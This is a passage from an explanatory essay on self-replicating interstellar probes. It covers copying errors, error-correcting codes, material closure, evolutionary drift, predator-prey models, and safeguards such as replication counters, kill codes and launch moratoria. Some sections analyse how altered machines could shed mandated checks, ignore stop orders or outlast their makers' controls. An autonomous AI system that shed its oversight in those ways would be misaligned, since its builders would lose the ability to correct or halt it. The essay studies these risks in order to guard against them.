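Kowald first argues that the builders would want probes that copy themselves quickly. Each more distant star would be worth less to them, because it would pose less of a military threat and add less to what they had already learned. News from it would also arrive long after they had died. Kowald estimates that even people who had abolished ageing would live only about 1,000 years on average, because of accidents and disease.

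Copying is fastest at an intermediate level of accuracy. Higher accuracy slows it down because the factory rejects more parts and has to build more inspection equipment, while very low accuracy slows it down because badly made machines work poorly. Kowald argues that the accuracy that gives the fastest copying is below the threshold at which errors level off.

That last step is the weak one, because his curve of copying time against accuracy is a sketch without data, and the fastest point could just as well lie above the threshold. Even if he is right about the first copy, the more accurate design may pull ahead in later generations. Suppose better inspection cuts the loss from 5 per cent to 0.01 per cent but lengthens the first build from 500 years to 600. The less accurate line stays ahead for seven generations, but its builds keep slowing, and the more accurate line has overtaken it by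 the eighth, 40 light-years from home and about 8,800 years after the start.

Builders interested only in the nearest stars might therefore make the choice Kowald expects. But he wants to explain why no probe from anywhere has reached the solar system, and his explanation requires every civilisation to make that choice. A single patient civilisation would be an exception, and anyone planning a mission of many thousands of years is already more patient than his explanation allows.

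### How well codes protect the blueprint

Alex Ellery rejects Kowald's conclusion. In *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022), he replies that error-correcting codes can make copying as accurate as the builders want. In *Self-Replicating Probes Are a Reliable Strategy for ETI* (2024), he adds that a cell must spend energy physically repairing its DNA, whereas a computer only has to flip a bit back. He suggests giving extra protection to the most important instructions, such as how many offspring to build.

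Storing several copies of a probe's blueprint and comparing them regularly could keep it almost free of errors. Suppose each probe keeps three copies of Freitas's 9-trillion-bit blueprint in memory as reliable as the Gaia satellite's, and compares them daily. If bit flips are independent, the chance of even one uncorrected error is about 1 in 350 per 1,000-year generation. Over 20,000 generations, about 57 bits would change. With five copies, the chance of any change over the same period falls to about three in a billion.

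A shared fault, such as a bug in the copying program, would still be a danger. One defence is a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole blueprint. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) describe a system in which the checksum acts as a key, and construction stops if it doesn't match. With a 256-bit checksum, a random change would have less than a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of passing unnoticed. The check would have to run on a part of the computer that the bug could not affect.

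### Twenty-three generations or twenty thousand?

Ellery also argues that the blueprint has to survive only 23 generations of copying for probes to spread through the Galaxy. In his 2022 paper, he gets a similar figure, 24, by assuming that each probe builds two offspring and keeps working, so the number of probes triples every generation. After 23 generations there would be 3²³, or about 94 billion, probes, which is close to low estimates of the number of stars in the Galaxy.

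This count leaves out how far the probes have to travel. If each generation flies 5 light-years, 23 generations reach only 115 light-years from home. At Ellery's own figure for the density of nearby stars, a sphere of that radius contains about 25,000 stars, which would mean nearly 4 million probes per star. Crossing 100,000 light-years in 5-light-year hops takes 20,000 generations.

Probes could spread in fewer generations by flying farther each time, but they would age much more in flight. In the strategy that Valdes and Freitas (1980) describe in *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, each probe sends some of its offspring to distant regions, which their descendants then fill in. The target stars are about 13 light-years apart. If every probe builds ten offspring, three generations after the original are enough to visit 1,111 stars,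 but the longest flight is 137 light-years and takes about 1,400 years at 0.1*c*. To cross the whole Galaxy in 23 generations, probes would have to average more than 4,300 light-years per flight, which would take more than 43,000 years at that speed.

With five copies of the blueprint, running for 20,000 generations instead of 23 hardly affects the stored data, but it greatly affects physical errors. At Kowald's 5 per cent loss per generation, a probe of the 23rd generation would still have 31 per cent of its original function and could build a successor in about 2,000 years. For the line to last 20,000 generations, the loss would have to be less than about 0.012 per cent per generation.

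### Faults outside the blueprint

Ellery treats Kowald's errors as mutations in stored information, but Kowald wrote that the decay happens "without a single bit being changed". An error-correcting code can restore the instruction to make a shaft 20 millimetres wide, but it can't stop a worn machine from following that instruction and making the shaft 20.1 millimetres wide. This matters because Ellery (2022) says in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* that, of the safeguards he had examined earlier for factories on the Moon, only error-correcting codes would suit an interstellar probe.

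Freitas and Merkle quote two writers on copying errors. Chris Phoenix, a nanotechnology researcher, pointed out that a construction error in a robot arm might make the arms it builds more likely to have the same error. Yudkowsky compared such faults to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold without any change in DNA. He imagined a defect that leaves a lever working but reappears in every lever it helps to make.

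Faults of this kind could also undermine the mission specification. Suppose each probe calibrates its offspring's life detector against its own, and the new detector is always 2 per cent less sensitive. After 35 generations, the detectors have lost about half their sensitivity. As when learning alters a detector, the rule against landing near living things now gives less protection, though its wording is unchanged. The fault wouldn't slow copying, because a factory doesn't need a life detector to build a probe. Kowald's single measure of function cannot represent a line of probes that loses its safeguards but still reproduces well.

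Physical differences can change how a computer behaves too. Ellery and Eiben propose in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* that neural networks be printed directly as electrical circuits, with fixed settings so that the machine cannot learn anything unexpected. But they acknowledge that such circuits need fine adjustment because no two come out exactly alike. Letting the probe make these adjustments gives it some freedom to change its own behaviour, but without them the same blueprint can produce probes that behave differently.

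### Measuring against atoms

The remedy is for each probe to calibrate its tools against standards it makes itself, instead of against its parent's tools. Laboratories measure length with lasers tuned to a wavelength that iodine absorbs, which is the same at every star. By counting the waves, a probe could measure a one-metre bar to within a thousandth of a millimetre if it kept the temperature steady. Rulers calibrated this way would be as accurate in the thousandth generation as in the first. The probe could also check a life detector with a gas mixture prepared from pure chemicals.

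Some methods also produce parts more accurate than the tools that made them. Machinists can make flat plates without a flat plate to copy by scraping three plates until every pair fits together, however the plates are turned. Two plates can fit if one bulges and the other is hollow, but all three pairs can fit only if all the plates are flat. Methods like these bring *a* below 1 in the earlier formula.

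Inspections work only for the properties that somebody thought to measure. A bearing can have the right dimensions and still fail early because of a speck of oxide inside the steel. A sensible final check would be to have each new probe make a set of its most critical parts before it leaves, while the parent can still compare them with the standards and correct a fault. This would reveal many defects that affect copying, though not ones that take centuries to appear.

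Factories on Earth already combine automatic machining with automatic measurement, but they can't run for long without human help. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* includes an account from someone whose former company had been trying to fully automate production for more than a decade. Its robotic cells machined, cleaned and measured parts, and commonly ran for six hours or more without intervention. Freitas's factory would have to run for 500 years, about 730,000 times as long as six hours.

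Freitas suggested rehearsing the whole process in the solar system before sending a probe to another star. One generation would take about 1,000 years, and engineers would then have to tell a loss of 0.01 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent, because only the smaller loss would let the line of probes cross the Galaxy.

### Can a probe make all its own parts?

The calculations so far assume that a probe can make every part, even if it makes some badly. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (sgeos, 2026) rightly treats being able to make a part and making it well as separate problems. Closure is the share of its own parts that a self-replicating machine can make. A probe with closure below 100 per cent must carry the remaining parts, which engineers call "vitamins".

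In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026), Peter Marinko, who has worked in metallurgy and industrial process engineering, argues that most discussions skip the hardest part of replication, turning rock into usable materials. He points out that industry on Earth uses gravity and water to help concentrate ore, but an asteroid has almost no gravity and no flowing water. Furnaces are also difficult because they need heat-resistant linings, and making a lining requires a furnace.

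Marinko worries more about closure. *Replicating Systems Concepts* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a self-replicating lunar factory from a NASA-sponsored study. According to Marinko, the study assumed 90 to 96 per cent closure, but the missing few per cent were the hardest items to make: computer chips, precision bearings, sensors and electrical insulation.

A closure of 96 per cent, if measured by mass, would be far too low for Freitas's interstellar design. His factory and new probe together weigh about 906,000 tons without fuel, so the missing 4 per cent would come to about 36,000 tons, while SEED weighs only 443 tons. Even if SEED consisted entirely of vitamins, the factory would need a closure of more than 99.95 per cent.

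In *What the Comments Taught Me*, Marinko (2026) accepts some of the several solutions readers offered to these problems. He had treated carbon for insulation as scarce, but Adam Crowl pointed out that some asteroids are 3 to 5 per cent organic material. Marinko agrees, though a probe would still have to concentrate it. He also accepts that magnetic fields could hold and melt nickel-iron without a furnace. This takes more energy than using a furnace, whose walls keep heat in, and it doesn't help extract metal from oxides, which needs a hot, closed container. Abelard Lindsey, citing a friend's research, thought the lining problem might take a decade or two to solve.

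Another reader, Randy Chung, suggested starting with crude tools and using them to make better ones, as people did. A factory growing by 1 per cent a day would double in 70 days. Marinko replied that people had air, water and concentrated ores all along, and that a factory able to make 99 per cent of itself stops growing when its stock of the other 1 per cent runs out.

Several readers objected, pointing out that life shows self-replication is possible. Marinko answers that life succeeds by tolerating errors and losing most of its offspring, whereas a probe has to build a particular machine to exact tolerances. This explains why copying a bacterium's strategy would not be enough, but it doesn't show that precise replication is impossible, and he doesn't claim that it does. He has started a design study, Project Hephaistos, to list every part that a probe cannot make for itself and the weight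 of each.

Computer chips are likely to stay on that list longest. Ellery's group has printed electric motors and hopes to make electronics from vacuum tubes, which need only a few materials, but in 2022 it had not yet printed a working active component. Ellery and Eiben report a two-neuron hardware network that steers a small robot around obstacles. A printed network with a trillion connections, about as many as in the language model considered earlier, would weigh 10,000 tons even if each connection weighed only a hundredth of a gram.

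A probe could instead carry finished chips, as it might for repairs. Alex Tolley proposed a mother ship that travels from star to star and builds simpler probes until it runs out of vitamins, the parts it cannot make itself. Marinko calculates the number of generations by dividing the stock by the amount each copy uses. That works if each probe builds only one successor, but in a branching population the same calculation gives the total number of copies. Suppose the first probe carries a ton of chips and each copy needs 10 kilograms. If each probe builds one successor and hands over the remaining stock, the line lasts for 100 generations and travels 500 light-years. If each probe builds two and divides the stock between them, the chips run out in the sixth generation.

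Chips from Earth also could not inherit faults from a parent probe's factory. A single line of probes crossing the Galaxy in 20,000 hops would need 200 tons of these chips, less than half the mass of SEED. But if each hop and build together took 1,000 years, the last chips would have to work after 20 million years in storage.

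## Selection and runaway growth among self-replicating probes

Probes that depend on chips from Earth can copy themselves only until the chips run out. Probes that could make every part themselves would have no such limit, and some copying errors might then produce a variant that spreads.

### When copying becomes evolution

Evolution requires that individuals differ, that they pass on those differences, and that some kinds leave more offspring than others. Self-replicating probes would have inheritance by design, and any copying error that leaves a probe working would add variation. Ellery and Eiben conclude that every machine that copies its own hereditary information is subject to Darwinian evolution.

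How much a rare error matters depends mostly on what it does to reproduction. Suppose a billion probes each take 1,000 years to make a copy, and losses keep the total steady and strike every kind equally. A copying error then alters one of them. If its descendants survive the first few generations, this is their share of the population after 100,000 years:

| Time an altered probe takes to make a copy | Share of all probes |
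|---|---|
| 1,100 years | effectively none |
| 1,000 years | 1 in a billion |
| 900 years | 1 in 450,000 |
| 800 years | 3% |
| 700 years | more than 99.9% |

A probe could copy itself faster by dropping work that copying doesn't require. Suppose the builders, as a precaution, require a 200-year search for life before a probe may mine anything. An error that deletes this requirement cuts the copying time from 1,000 years to 800, and after about 120,000 years the altered probes are in the majority. Surveys, inspections and reports home all take time or material, so selection would tend to remove them.

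Runaway growth can start without selection, through the loss of a single instruction. Freitas's seed factory doubles its mass every 52 years and is meant to stop growing after 500. If it lost the instruction to stop and never ran short of energy or usable ore, it would match the mass of the solar system's asteroid belt in about 2,700 years. A real factory would run short of something before then.

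### One altered copy in 100 billion

Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, puts the number of copies needed to explore the Galaxy at about 100 billion, roughly one for each star. If each copy has a chance *p* of an undetected change, the chance of at least one altered probe among *N* copies is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ *Np* (when *Np* is small)

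To keep this chance at 1 per cent, *p* must be about 0.01/10¹¹, or 10⁻¹³.

Good storage alone comes close to that. With five copies of Freitas's blueprint, stored and compared as in the last section, each probe has a chance of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ of an uncorrected change in 1,000 years, if bit flips are independent. With three copies, the chance is 1 in 350, as calculated in that section, so about 290 million of the 100 billion probes would have an altered blueprint.

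A 128-bit checksum adds far more protection than the mission needs. It misses random corruption about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ of the time, so even if all 100 billion blueprints were corrupt, the chance that any would pass is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸.

An altered probe could still be built if the part that verifies the checksum is faulty. Suppose one blueprint in a million is corrupt and, independently, one checker in a million approves everything. The chance of both faults in the same copy is 10⁻¹², which gives about a 10 per cent chance of at least one altered probe in 10¹¹ copies. A checksum also can't detect a fault in the factory's tools, because it covers only the blueprint. Nor does it protect against deliberate change, since anyone who rewrites the blueprint can calculate a new checksum to match. A digital signature would prevent that if the private key stayed on Earth, but the probes could then never approve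 improvements of their own.

The limit of 10⁻¹³ may be too strict, since most random changes to a machine break it. If only one undetected change in a million produced a probe that still copied itself and did so faster, a rate of 10⁻⁷ would be low enough. Nobody knows the proportion. The limit may also be too loose, since it assumes 100 billion copies, or only one per star. If every probe wore out and replaced itself once in 1,000 years, a million years would require 1,000 times as many copies, and the limit would fall to 10⁻¹⁶. A mission that stopped at 1,000 copies could tolerate a rate of 10⁻⁵.

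### Sagan and Newman against Tipler

Tipler (1980) based his case against the existence of other civilisations on how easily such probes would spread. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) reports a calculation by the astronomer Jason Wright that even at speeds like Voyager's, a wave of probes moving from star to star could reach the whole Galaxy within 2 billion years.

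Tipler's critics saw the same ease as a reason not to launch. In *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a set of readers' letters published in Physics Today in March 1982, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford wrote that cosmic rays would steadily alter the machines. Their motives might change, and they might compete with their makers for raw materials or even return and destroy the biosphere. He expected a wise society to keep its probes within a few hundred parsecs, or roughly 1,000 light-years, of home.

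Wiley recounts that Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that a cautious civilisation would never build self-replicating probes, because a mutation might lead the probes to wipe out their makers, or to escape every limit on their numbers and turn all the matter in the Galaxy into more probes. Tipler had already acknowledged in his paper that mutation was a danger, but he argued that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead, and could build in restrictions that stop an altered copy from ever working.

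Wiley sides with Tipler and compares probe replication to cell division. A human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times the number of probe copies needed to explore the Galaxy, yet many people never develop cancer. He infers that the risk of a "cancer" among all the probes would be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk, even before engineers improved on biology.

Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, object that a probe is much more complicated than a cell, since it probably has complex software and many components that each correspond to a cell. If a probe had a million parts that could each go wrong as a cell can, exploring the Galaxy would involve 10¹⁷ chances of failure, ten times as many as a human life. They still agree with Wiley that fear of mutation would not deter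 every civilisation.

Wiley also argues that an advanced civilisation's probes would be at least as intelligent as people and would notice if one of their offspring were dangerously abnormal. He proposes that if the disaster is unimaginable among a group of wise humans exploring the Galaxy, nobody should expect it of probes. This assumes that an error would leave a probe's judgement intact, but a parent whose judgement has changed may see nothing wrong with offspring that share the change.

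Tipler is more convincing about stored data, where error rates can be lower than the mission requires. But a restriction works only against detected faults, and nobody has shown that a factory or a learned model can keep its rate of undetected faults anywhere near as low as one in 10¹³. Until someone does, Sagan and Newman's caution is the better guide for a builder, though it is a poor prediction of what every civilisation would do.

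### Probes that prey on other probes

In another letter in Physics Today, Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj suggested that some probes would eventually stop recognising their fellows and take them apart for materials. A finished probe is a richer source than an asteroid. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand developed the idea in 2005, proposing that such predators might keep the number of probes down. This would offer an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have found no sign of other civilisations in such an old Galaxy.

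Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested this answer with the Lotka-Volterra equations, which biologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits. He simulated 500 linked stars. At each one, the number of prey *R* and the number of predators *P*, both in thousands, change as follows:

d*R*/d*t* = *b*_R *R*(1 − *R*/*K*) − *d*_R *RP* + arrivals − departures

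d*P*/d*t* = *b*_P *PR* − *d*_P *P* + arrivals − departures

Prey multiply at the rate *b*_R until they approach *K*, the largest number the star's resources can support, and predators destroy them at a rate set by *d*_R. Predators multiply only by consuming prey, at a rate set by *b*_P, and die at the rate *d*_P.

In Forgan's main example, *K* is 20, *b*_R is 0.6, *d*_R is 1.33, and the other two rates are 1. Without travel between stars, the second equation balances when *R* is 1, and the first then gives a *P* of about 0.43. Each star ends up with about 1,000 prey and 430 predators, compared with 20,000 prey if there were no predators. The predators cut the prey population by 95 per cent, but 1,000 probes per star is still far too many to explain why nobody has seen one.

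The populations first rise and fall over about 9 million years, then settle. When Forgan varied the prey's growth rate or the available resources from star to star, the swings continued, but large numbers of prey survived in every version. His rates are illustrative. Even without predators, his prey take more than a million years to double, whereas Freitas expected a probe to copy itself in about 1,000 years.

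Wiley doubts that predators could catch their prey, because both kinds fly at the same top speed and must stop to copy themselves, so the leading prey stay ahead. This holds only if predators take as long as prey to copy themselves, and Forgan thinks cannibalism would probably be the most energy-efficient way to do it. If stars are 5 light-years apart, flights take 500 years, and prey need another 500 years to build a copy but predators only 200, predators that start 100 light-years behind the front will reach it in about 47,000 years. Nicholson and Forgan note that Wiley concedes that probes that stay at stars already explored would be exposed to attack, and a mission meant to watch planets for millennia would depend on those probes.

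Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, think Forgan's predators resemble foxes too closely. A fox starves without rabbits, but a probe that began to consume other probes would probably still be able to mine asteroids. Their equations, with *x* for the original probes and *y* for the predators, are:

d*x*/d*t* = α*x* − β*xy* − *Bx*

d*y*/d*t* = δ*xy* − γ*y* + *Ay* + *Bx*

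The original probes multiply at the rate α, lose members to predators at a rate set by β, and mutate into predators at the rate *B*. Predators multiply by consuming prey at a rate set by δ and die at the rate γ. The new term, *Ay*, is the predators' growth from ordinary raw materials.

If *A* is larger than γ, predators multiply even when they have nothing to hunt. Once *y* exceeds (α − *B*)/β, they destroy the originals faster than the originals can replace themselves. In the paper's example, α is 1, β is 0.5, γ is 0.2, δ is 0.1, *A* is 0.95 and *B* is 0.01. The threshold for *y* is therefore about 2, and the predators soon pass it because they double at least once every 0.92 units of time. The originals die out, and the predators then spread about as fast as the originals would have without mutation. The same happens if *B* is zero and the mutation occurs only once. If *A* is zero instead,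 so that predators live on prey alone, the two populations typically keep rising and falling.

Both papers argue from their results that predators cannot explain the Fermi paradox, but the results differ greatly for a mission planner. Forgan's equations leave a reduced population of probes that may still be following its instructions, while those of Chen and colleagues leave a Galaxy full of probes, none of which still has the original design.

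Neither paper estimates how likely a predator is to appear. Forgan places predators beside the prey at the start, and Chen and colleagues choose a value for *B*. If their unit of time is roughly one copying time, a *B* of 0.01 is 100 billion times the error rate of 10⁻¹³ calculated earlier. If *B* were as low as that error rate, builders might expect no predator unless somebody made one on purpose.

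### Limiting the number of copies

Ellery proposes limiting replication with a counter modelled on telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes that shorten each time a cell divides. Each probe would have a tail of blank memory cells. Before copying itself, the probe would physically remove one cell, and its offspring would start with the same shortened tail. When no cells remained, copying would stop. If each probe built two offspring per generation and kept working, 13 cells would limit the population to 3¹³, or about 1.6 million.

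To give two offspring tails of equal length, the probe needs a second counter that records how many offspring it has built in the current generation. Ellery acknowledges that if this counter sticks, the probe may keep building without using up its tail, and compares the result to cancer.

Ellery's backup safeguard is a computer virus stored in the probe's memory, which activates if the probe starts a third offspring. The virus would ruin the settings of the neural networks that the factory prints as circuits. Setting every connection to zero might not be enough, because fine metal whiskers can grow across a gap and reconnect a circuit. Ellery therefore suggests replacing the settings with ones that make each network output only its own settings.

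Suppose the second counter sticks in one probe in a million, and the virus fails in one case in a thousand. Among 100 billion probes, about 100 would escape both safeguards. They would leave the most descendants, so selection would favour the failure the safeguards were meant to prevent.

A generation counter also works poorly for long journeys. Crossing the Galaxy in 5-light-year hops takes 20,000 generations, and a counter set that high would not usefully limit how many probes could build up around one star. A better rule would limit the total number of copies. The first probe could carry a fixed number of permits and divide those it had left among its offspring. The permits could be chips that only Earth could make, like those in the last section, because software permits would be easy to duplicate.

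A fixed stock of chips would be an interstellar version of the supply-based kill switches that Ellery and Eiben designed for factories on the Moon. People on Earth could withhold salt, whose sodium and chlorine are scarce in lunar rock. A central depot on the Moon could withhold tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium obtained from asteroid ore. Neither switch would suit an interstellar probe, which would gather its own materials with nobody there to withhold them. The stock of chips would restore a limit on replication, but nobody could raise that limit if the mission went well, and it would stop working if a probe learned to make chips.

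### Designs that cannot evolve

Freitas and Merkle recommend designing self-replicating machines without the capacity to evolve. They note that von Neumann wanted his self-copying machine to be able to develop into more complex machines. He therefore let its constructor follow any description, and preferred one that listed the steps of construction, like a recipe. An error early in a recipe can change the whole machine, while an error in a blueprint, which lists parts and their positions, tends to change one part. Errors in recipes can therefore produce a wide range of variants for selection to act on.

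A safer probe would use a blueprint and a factory that could make only the parts on its list. Freitas and Merkle quote Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, who thinks mechanical replicators are too brittle to evolve by accident. Living things can often tolerate a slightly different part, but in a machine a gear of the wrong size usually jams. Drexler calls a replicator that could evolve "a distinct and challenging goal". Ellery and Eiben mention experiments with Avida, a program in which pieces of software copy themselves and compete. The experiments showed that some self-copying programs cannot evolve, because every possible mutation stops them from copying themselves.

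Builders could not test every mutation of a 9-trillion-bit blueprint, but they could choose a structure in which small changes usually do serious damage. But the same rigidity would limit a probe's ability to cope with a new place. A factory that needs tungsten would stop working at a star where it found none, while a more flexible one might redesign the parts that use it. Missions that depend on invention, such as a Philosopher's, are therefore the hardest to make safe this way.

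Software that learns could reintroduce variation even if the factory were rigid. If parent probes pass on their notes or retrained models, their offspring can inherit changes that never appear in the blueprint. Ellery and Eiben propose fixed networks, which would prevent this and would let the machines receive messages but not send any to one another.

They doubt that engineers could safely allow some evolution and steer it, because "partial control is no control" and partial control creates an illusion of safety. That goes too far, since reducing the rate of undetected changes from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹³ would cut the expected number of altered probes among 100 billion from 100 to 0.01. But the illusion could do harm if it persuaded people to launch a mission they would otherwise have cancelled.

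### Inspection and kill codes

Probes could also inspect one another. A parent can inspect its offspring before launch, but any altered probe that gets through will inspect the next generation by its altered standards. An inspector from a different branch would be more independent, but both branches would still share the original design, and the inspector would have to travel between stars or wait years for an answer by radio.

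It is also unclear what an inspector should do about an altered probe. Refusing to supply parts would be harmless but might achieve nothing. Any inspector allowed to destroy altered probes would be a potential predator. If inspectors examined 100 billion healthy probes and wrongly condemned one in a million, they would destroy 100,000. A reader's comment at Centauri Dreams imagines a civilisation that sends out slowly mutating machines to hunt other people's replicators and then destroy whoever built them, which is what the civilisation feared other people's probes would do.

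A kill code would let each probe disable itself. Chen and colleagues discuss a version in which the probe stops gathering materials when it has changed too much to recognise the original design as "self". They advise against this because linking recognition to foraging makes it more likely that a single mutation will affect both, which could produce a predator that feeds only on the original probes. In their equations, that means *A* is zero, so the number of probes stops growing exponentially and either cycles or becomes steady.

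Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want the probes to keep spreading, even if mutants replace the originals. Ellery wants to stop uncontrolled growth, and by that standard a predator that limited the total number of probes and left some of the originals intact would be the less harmful outcome. Chen and colleagues' advice to leave out a kill code therefore doesn't apply to Ellery's proposals.

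Their engineering point does carry over. A safeguard that shares parts with the system it controls can fail along with it (a common-cause failure). Ellery's virus is stored in the same kind of magnetic memory as the blueprint and attacks networks that the probe needs for everything else. A builder who wants containment should keep the kill code but put it on separate hardware, and trigger it when a checksum fails or there are too many offspring, instead of relying on a judgement about what counts as "self".

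### Launches that nobody can call back

All these safeguards depend on the probes' builders choosing to include them. In a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone argues that some dangers, including self-replicating machines, could threaten a whole galaxy and need only one group to start them. As settlements spread out of one another's reach, the chance that at least one of them starts such a danger keeps growing. Stone concludes that effective controls would have to exist before interstellar settlement begins.

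Suppose there are 10,000 independent settlements, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per century of releasing replicators that nobody can control. The chance of at least one release is then about 1 per cent per century and about 63 per cent over 10,000 years. These results depend on the one-in-a-million figure, which is invented, and on the settlements staying independent. If they shared rules and monitored one another, the chance could be much lower.

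A release discovered late would be very hard to reverse. If each probe builds two others every 1,000 years and keeps working, one probe could become about 59,000 after 10,000 years, scattered among the roughly 2,000 stars within 50 light-years. A faster craft could catch a single probe, but a fleet would have to search all of those systems while the probes kept copying themselves. A stop order sent by radio would overtake all the probes, but the altered ones might be the ones that no longer responded to it.

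Forgan objects to such proposals on the grounds that civilisations are not united enough to keep a moratorium, and that technology will eventually allow a few individuals to build these probes illegally. Ellery thinks self-replicating machines are too useful for anyone to give up, and would rather work on controlling them. Both may be right that a permanent ban would fail, but neither shows that launching is safe. A temporary ban could still give engineers centuries to measure how often their factories make undetected errors.

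Restricting only self-replicating probes would still allow much exploration. A factory in the solar system could send an ordinary probe to each of the 2,000 nearest stars, and a fault in one probe could not be passed on to copies. Only much larger surveys would be hard to carry out without self-replication. Even for those, a distant factory could build probes that lacked the equipment to build others, so engineers would have to guard only the factory.

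A restriction would be easiest to enforce while replicators are enormous. Nobody could secretly collect the millions of tons of fusion fuel that Freitas's probe would need. If a later design weighed only a few kilograms, a group with Fermi Explorer's budget of $15 million might be able to send one without permission.
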